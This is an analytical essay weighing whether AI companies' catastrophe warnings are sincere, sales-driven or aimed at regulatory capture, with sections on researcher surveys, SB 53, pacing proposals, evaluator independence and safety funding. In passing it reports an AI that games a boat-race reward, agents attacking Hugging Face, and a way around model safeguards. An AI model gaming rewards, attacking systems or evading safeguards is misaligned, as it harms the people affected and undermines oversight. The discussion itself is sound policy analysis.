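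Serazio makes the mildest accusation. He describes the warnings as part of the sale, "intentional or not", and says that both the risks and the rewards can be real. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published in New Lines Magazine in 2023, took much the same view of Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried. It noted that talk of an AI apocalypse kept both men in the news as futurist gurus, but said they might actually have believed it. Jones's position is odder, because he accuses executives of crying wolf but also writes that the existential threat is "very real" and that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. He objects that exaggeration makes the public stop listening to warnings it needs to hear.

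Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026) that hype does harm by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not the hype is accurate. He therefore recommends contesting the power of those who spread it instead of learning more about the technology. This is a coherent way to study who gains from a claim, but a government that used it to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe would ignore both true and false warnings from rich companies.

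### Experts with nothing to sell

The blogger Scott Alexander published one of the fullest replies in October. He is a safety advocate who helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the marketing stories "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there.

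Alexander's best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Yann LeCun. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, or at least badly put, since Alexander himself reports that Hinton quit Google in 2023. Hinton had no affiliation after that, and he left so that he could speak more freely, which is good evidence that he is sincere. But because he had worked at Google for a decade, his example does little to show that people outside the industry reach the same conclusion independently. Bengio, a professor in Montréal, is a better example of that.

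LeCun, who is not worried, also has a financial stake in AI. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion, and by 2026 he was running an AI company worth $3 billion. If a financial stake discredits Altman's warnings, the same goes for LeCun's lack of concern.

Alexander also lists people who left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such people are hard to explain as salesmen. But they are less independent of one another than they appear on a list.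 In 2017 Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join.

### What 1,580 researchers said

A survey of people who were not chosen for their opinions is better evidence than a list of names. Alexander relies on a 2024 survey by the research project AI Impacts. He describes its 1,580 respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

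Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how the 2023 survey was run and says the other editions were very similar. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders, and 15% took part.

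The wording of the question affects what the answers mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a version that asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That would include a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the death of all humans within a decade, which is a much narrower and more alarming prediction.

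AI Impacts asked three versions of this question in 2023, one of them limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. Alexander doesn't say which version his "over half" comes from, so the change since 2023 could be large or very small.

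The median also hides deep disagreement among researchers. When the question had no time limit, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Newspapers reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although there was no such consensus. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey's result.

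Critics have also asked whether worried people were more likely to answer. Self-selection can skew results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the typical audience member put the danger at around 50% before the event began. Grace's best evidence against a similar distortion comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on AI risk, and their median was also 5%. This doesn't answer another objection she lists, that people with no practice in estimating probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller.

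*What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), argues against asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as prophets and conceals their uncertainty. It also notes that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024, the team asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers, and 5% said they worried most about hype.

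This survey also has weaknesses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, but the analysis covers only 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 invited. The survey also separates worries about "alignment and control", another 4% of answers, from existential risk, though loss of control is the usual explanation of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

The results of the two surveys conflict less than their authors' claims do. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster some day and still worry most about misinformation. Other experts spread their concern widely too. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for the period to 2030, only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

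The survey is good enough for Alexander's purpose. Grace says the forecasts are not highly reliable, and that one reason to collect them is to test the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. That belief is plainly false. She also compared academics with people in industry in 2023 and found a median of at least 5% in both groups, so companies are not alone in professing worry. Alexander goes too far when he says outsiders are "just as concerned". The typical respondent gave a modest probability to a broad range of disasters, mostly with no date, while Hubinger and Coxon fear extinction within about ten years. Opinion may have moved closer to theirs since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

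### Warnings older than the companies

Alexander also points out that the executives were giving these warnings before they had anything to sell. In October 2013 Dario Amodei discussed AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

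In 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI avert such a race by forming a coalition of laboratories under an international body. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, one of the company's most commercially minded leaders saw no business advantage in talking about catastrophe.

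This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude, though he may have exaggerated them since, and they may bring him some advantage. Seymour draws a different conclusion from part of the same story. He points out that fear of AI was one of the reasons Musk and others founded OpenAI as a rival to Google's DeepMind, and this sincere fear helped to raise money for the company.

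In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. People using fear as a sales pitch would sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one man's account of conversations that outsiders can't check, but it fits the other evidence that the leading figures mean what they say.

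### The models that were too dangerous to release

Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance. Companies also make narrower claims about danger, though, and outsiders can test some of those.

The precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei was its research director. OpenAI released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to generate fake news, spam and impersonations. It said that it was unsure of the danger and was withholding the model as an experiment in caution, but critics accused it of seeking publicity. Two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy that August, and OpenAI published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and people who think AI companies raise false alarms have cited it ever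 since.

In April 2026, as head of Anthropic, he did something similar when the company restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* remarks that Anthropic's executives "finally seem to have scared themselves". A follower of Merchant or Tenbarge would suspect that the restriction was marketing, since saying a model is too powerful for the public is a very effective way to advertise it.

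*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic was therefore right about part of the leap, but the evidence for the rest was weak.

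If the trend held, other models would have matched Mythos by about November, so restricting it could only give defenders a head start of about seven months, a short time to repair the world's software. The strict restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model.

A critic can point out that Anthropic enjoyed two months of publicity and then sold the product. Anthropic can reply that it gave up two months of general sales and used the time to build the safeguards and let others fix their software. Both accounts fit the facts, so the case is a poor guide to Anthropic's motives, but it shows that a warning can bring a company publicity and still be substantially true. Mythos differs in this from GPT-2, where no comparable outside measurement supported the alarm.

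### What a warning earns and costs

Frightening people does not appear to have put investors off Anthropic's stock offering. The company went public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, and sold about $81 billion in shares. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Its value in early September had been $965 billion.

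There is no good reason to credit the warnings with the difference. Anthropic's models were among the best available, which is reason enough to buy the shares. The price fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December, though nobody could point to any change in the probability of extinction. Investors have also backed the company founded by LeCun, who says there is nothing to worry about. The offering shows that months of talk about extinction did not drive investors away, which is not enough to support the marketing argument.

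The warnings' harm to AI companies is easier to trace than their benefit. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states in its title the obvious conclusion that some readers draw. On 12 November, a week before Anthropic's offering, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

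A warning of extinction can expose a company to an order to stop making its product, which an ordinary advertising slogan doesn't. The suit may fail, and it did not prevent the offering, but a company that cared only about sales would have to weigh this risk against whatever the warnings earn. However, American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks to their business, so a listed company's public warning serves partly to protect it legally against its own shareholders.

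The lawsuit also gives executives a new reason to choose their words carefully. If they keep predicting catastrophe while plaintiffs quote them in court, it will be harder to believe that they do it for the money. Silence would reveal little about their motives, since a lawyer would advise any executive to stop, sincere or not.

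## Do AI companies want regulation in order to shut out rivals?

Critics also accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture by using their warnings to bring about laws that competitors can't afford to obey. This accusation is easier to check than one about advertising, because anyone can read a bill and work out who would have to pay to comply.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle encountered this in 1976, when he joined a government council that reviewed proposed federal rules for needless cost. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled his surprise that companies did not always oppose expensive rules, and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

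Yandle explained this with the laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support them because nobody else can sell alcohol that day. The two groups never have to meet. The Baptists supply a public-spirited reason, and regulators are content because a simple ban is easy to enforce. Yandle's oldest example is the London weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. The model explains why a rule has support but leaves open whether the rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about drink.

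Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the model to AI in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described the people who fear extinction as sincere Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and free, openly released models. He added that people paid to study AI's dangers are probably bootleggers too.

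Andreessen also changed the theory. Yandle wrote that both groups gain, but Andreessen says that the bootleggers win and the Baptists end up as their cover, even when the Baptists are right. His evidence is that the biggest banks have grown much larger since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. That doesn't show that the Act caused their growth. Businesses also lobby to escape rules at least as often as they lobby to impose them on others. In 2018, for example, Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from the strictest supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for the change, collapsed in March 2023, three months before Andreessen's essay.

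Andreessen's own position also fits the model, because his firm profits if start-ups face no rules. Some of his evidence about other people's motives is poor. The scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed a link that was supposed to show universities paying people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that reported many benefits along with some concerns.

### Sacks against Clark

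In October 2025 the charge came from the White House. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, published the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* on the 13th. In it he compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He recalled an AI that OpenAI had trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It kept circling through the same target and setting the boat on fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI had begun to help build its successors.

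David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's AI adviser, responded the next day with a post accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark's speech is weak evidence that AI companies want regulation in order to shut out rivals. He asked AI companies to listen to labor groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or for government approval of new models, and a duty to publish information would do little to keep rivals out. Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" supports Sacks best.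 Clark plainly expected fear to make stronger laws possible, and he wanted to have proposals ready.

He called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei said in a statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted smaller companies from its main duties. He also promised to work with "anyone serious about getting this right", according to Market Briefs.

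The point about customers addresses only part of the charge. Start-ups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but those that train competing models are its rivals, and a law that burdened only the rivals would benefit Anthropic. Whether SB 53 does this depends on its thresholds.

### Who pays under SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. "Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. The maximum fine is $1 million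 per violation.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million for a single model. A company that can't spend that much on computing has no duties under the law.

Suppose the full set of duties costs each company $10 million a year in staff and paperwork, whatever its size. The figure is invented, and probably high for a law that mostly requires documents.

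| Developer | Computing used in training | Yearly revenue | Duties | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that builds an app on another company's model | None | Any | None | 0 |
| Maker of a cheap, efficient model | 3 × 10^24 | Any | None | 0 |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | The lighter set | Small |
| Company that has just grown past the revenue line | 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | All | 1.7% |
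| Giant | More than 10^26 | $50 billion | All | 0.02% |

The second row is roughly the amount of computing that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025. DeepSeek could therefore have competed with Anthropic while using a thirtieth of the threshold amount, and had no obligations under California's law.

The start-ups that Sacks worried about mostly fall in the exempt rows. As a share of revenue, compliance does cost a company that has just passed $500 million about 80 times more than it costs a giant. Yandle's theory predicts this kind of advantage, but here it is slight. A company that can spend $140 million on one training run will not go out of business over $10 million in compliance costs, so SB 53 would be a poor way for Anthropic to keep out newcomers, if that was its aim.

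The calculation would be different for a licence. If developers had to wait a year for approval before releasing a model, a large company could support itself with sales of its existing products, while a newcomer with one model and no revenue might run out of money.

### What the companies did about actual bills

The companies have often called for stricter regulation in public than they have lobbied for. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the year before to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. By the time of the report, Altman was touring the world asking for regulation. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

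California's SB 1047 is the best test, because it would have imposed real constraints. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophe, and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Elon Musk, whose AI company was then well behind the leaders, supported it. If the capture theory were right, we would expect roughly the reverse, with the leading companies supporting the bill and Musk opposing it.

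Anthropic's record on the bill is mixed. It first asked the legislature to remove a proposed state agency and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. The legislature made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security.

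Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal arrangements. Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support after Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's.

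They differed more sharply over preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried to block such laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. Amodei campaigned against the measure, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Until the end of 2025, the companies mostly tried to make strict bills milder. Anthropic accepted more regulation than the others, but largely in the form of a duty to publish what it already published. In congressional testimony in June 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its safety testing with the government as voluntary and stressed that it "retains full autonomy" over releases. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic preferred rules that put little burden on it, but that is a different accusation from wanting rules that destroy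 competitors.

### The charge in 2026

Amodei's requests for regulation grew in 2026, and so did suspicion of his motives. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, called this "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks also says that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune replied in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since an industry can thrive because regulation protects the companies already in it.

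On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

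1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
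3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying what the other side does.

Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

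In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Amodei's rivals Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all chief executives, backed him within hours, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Trent adds that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat".

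Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he only ever favors regulation that gives it an advantage within the industry. The endorsements from Altman and Musk weaken this version of the charge, because they would have had every reason to object if that were the whole story. But a cartel benefits all its members, so their agreement is also what one would expect if the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from everyone else. This motive explains the employees' position less well. Many own shares, but they asked for government capacity and international talks, which would not obviously keep out a competitor. By October, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) was describing researchers who publicly criticized their own employers and pushed them toward more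 oversight.

People on the right and the left now make the accusation, but they want opposite things. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. By Yandle's account, they often call for regulation, though not of that kind. Trump and Sacks can't both be right about the effect, since a rule that ruins the leading companies wouldn't protect them from rivals. On the left, Noah thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). Karpf would like the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers to hold the companies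 liable for harm.

### A speed limit for the leaders

The second step of Amodei's plan deserves the most suspicion. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because customers get worse products while the companies save money. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told AI companies to "stop pretending" that the law must give way so they can "form a cartel". Amodei himself wrote that pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is attractive to the company in front.

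A serious counterargument is that companies in a race can only slow down together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the danger, and that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. But sharing test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on a rate of progress, and a legislature could allow only the sharing.

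Whether a speed limit protects the leaders also depends on how legislators write it. If it caps how much every developer may improve each year, the ranking stays as it is, with Anthropic near the top. If it sets a level of ability that no model may pass without extra safeguards, developers below that level can continue at full speed and erase Anthropic's lead while it waits. In his September essay, Amodei refers to limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, which could mean either kind.

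### Who would check the checkers

Regulatory capture can also mean that companies don't need to write the rules because they influence whoever enforces them. Critics of the first step have this meaning in mind. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as a suitable evaluator, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have the government and the threat of heavy fines behind them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argued that an evaluator doing similar work beside its staff for a fifth of the money would eventually apply for one. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

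Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

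The evaluators' own rules don't close the gap either. Twelve organizations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which asks companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the movement of staff between such groups and the industry. Page Hedley, for example, is a former OpenAI adviser who now runs the evaluation group Guidelight. But Hedley has also criticized OpenAI's leaders, which shows the limits of tracing staff moves, because a former employee can be a company's best-informed critic. The more damaging follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds that the forum's conflict-of-interest standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a company from rewarding a favorable report with future access.

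Anthropic has conceded part of this. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would be harder to dismiss as an ally of the leading AI companies.

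These are good objections to the plan as a safeguard, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that it would keep out rivals, since a friendly inspector is no obstacle to a newcomer either. Both criticisms could be true only if the law required embedded evaluators and there were too few of them. A newcomer might then wait months for a team while Anthropic already had one. Legislators could prevent this by funding more evaluators or, as SB 53 does, by exempting smaller developers.

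### What would show capture

The most direct evidence would be an internal document, such as a memo recommending a rule because it would hurt a competitor. Nobody has produced one. The contents of the proposals can provide less direct evidence. A company that wanted protection would resist exemptions for small developers, ask for licenses that are slow to obtain, seek a federal law that overrides stricter state ones, and try to make compliance a defense against lawsuits.

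Amodei has taken the other side on most of these. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. A company doesn't gain much from capturing a federal regulator if states can still pass stricter laws and injured people can still sue.

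The government has hardly behaved as if Anthropic had captured it. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the White House used export controls in June 2026 to shut down two of Anthropic's new models over a reported way around their safeguards. Amodei had tried to explain to officials why he saw no need to take the model down. This is weak evidence about his intentions, since Sacks accuses Anthropic of attempting capture, and an attempt can fail. It does suggest that Anthropic likes regulation less when officials have wide discretion and use it against the company.

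The evidence that AI companies want regulation in order to shut out rivals is more modest. Amodei wants governments to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which would raise rivals' costs more than its own. But someone who sincerely believed in those practices would also adopt them first and then ask for a law. Amodei also wants companies to be able to coordinate on how fast they develop AI. He backs three bills to tighten controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese laboratories whose free models compete with Claude. This is the clearest case in which a policy he supports would weaken particular rivals, and Sacks's complaint about start-ups doesn't cover it. There is also a national-security argument for the bills.

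Helping a big company doesn't make a rule bad. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, began to support international limits on them in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes, which made it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. The 1987 treaty still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering, because the scientists who warned about the chemicals were right.

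## Is the alarm, or the backlash against it, paid for?

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening governments into regulation. A month later he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had talked Americans into distrusting AI, with about a billion dollars from a few rich donors. Safety advocates have since replied that industry money drives the attacks on them, and both sides can point to real payments.

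### The billion-dollar claim

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks described a network of effective altruists whose backers included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud in 2023. As evidence that their "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

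The poll doesn't support him. Stanford University's AI Index, which publishes these figures, also includes results from a few years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. When the polling firm Ipsos asked the same question then, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans took the favorable view. The gap already existed, and Americans became slightly more positive while the donors were spending.

The money is real. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the historian of the techlash, who has spent years mapping the organizations that work on existential risk from AI. Her map lists hundreds, including university laboratories, think tanks, campaign groups and blogs. She traces much of their funding to four people: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She concludes that this is "not a grassroots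 movement" but a top-down one.

### How Weiss-Blatt counts

In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year, Weiss-Blatt put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars. She added up grants that effective altruist funders had disclosed on their websites and entries in two public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. She left out grants for work on privacy, fairness, jobs and disinformation. Critics of AI's present harms have donors too. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million to such work.

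A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt put the total at $1.6 billion, roughly triple her earlier figure. Most of the increase came from cryptocurrency that Buterin had given the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which the institute had converted into $665 million. In her earlier article, she had written that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. Buterin's gift and the roughly $780 million she counted from Open Philanthropy make up about nine-tenths of the new total.

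Neither the $665 million nor the $780 million is a good measure of what anyone spent on persuading the public. A charity that receives $665 million can keep most of it for years. The $780 million covers three of Open Philanthropy's programs, two of which are for global catastrophes in general, including pandemics. Weiss-Blatt regards the programs as different names for the same cause. Much of the AI money paid for technical research, and some went to the industry, including $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

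Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He is right that hundreds of organizations can share a vocabulary without taking orders from anyone. But the funding is concentrated, as Weiss-Blatt says and people who depend on it confirm. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant-seekers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025. The other funders it lists gave about $150 million combined, so a group that loses Coefficient's support has few other funders to turn to.

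The bulletin also forecasts far more money in 2026, with about $1 billion from Coefficient and perhaps $1.8 billion altogether, though some of this money is listed twice. Sacks's figure of $1 billion is therefore no longer a high estimate, even for a single year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is one of the largest new sources, at an expected $250 million. That stake makes it an unlikely sponsor of a plot against the AI industry.

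The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives larger figures, claiming that a network around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* compares the report to a wall of red string and notes the group's financial links to a think tank run by a former chief of staff to Donald Trump. The $5.9 billion can't all be for warnings about AI, because AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports and received around two-fifths of its grants in 2025.

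Sacks could make a better case from the donors' investments. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so they have helped finance both the warnings and a company that might profit from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them, which would mean the money has made the movement milder.

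### Paid messengers

Until recently, the donors mostly tried to persuade officials, academics and other influential people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a newer effort to reach the general public through people with online audiences. The British campaign group ControlAI has paid YouTube creators to cover AI risk. One sponsored video drew 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science program SciShow drew 1.8 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 in total across 2025 and 2026.

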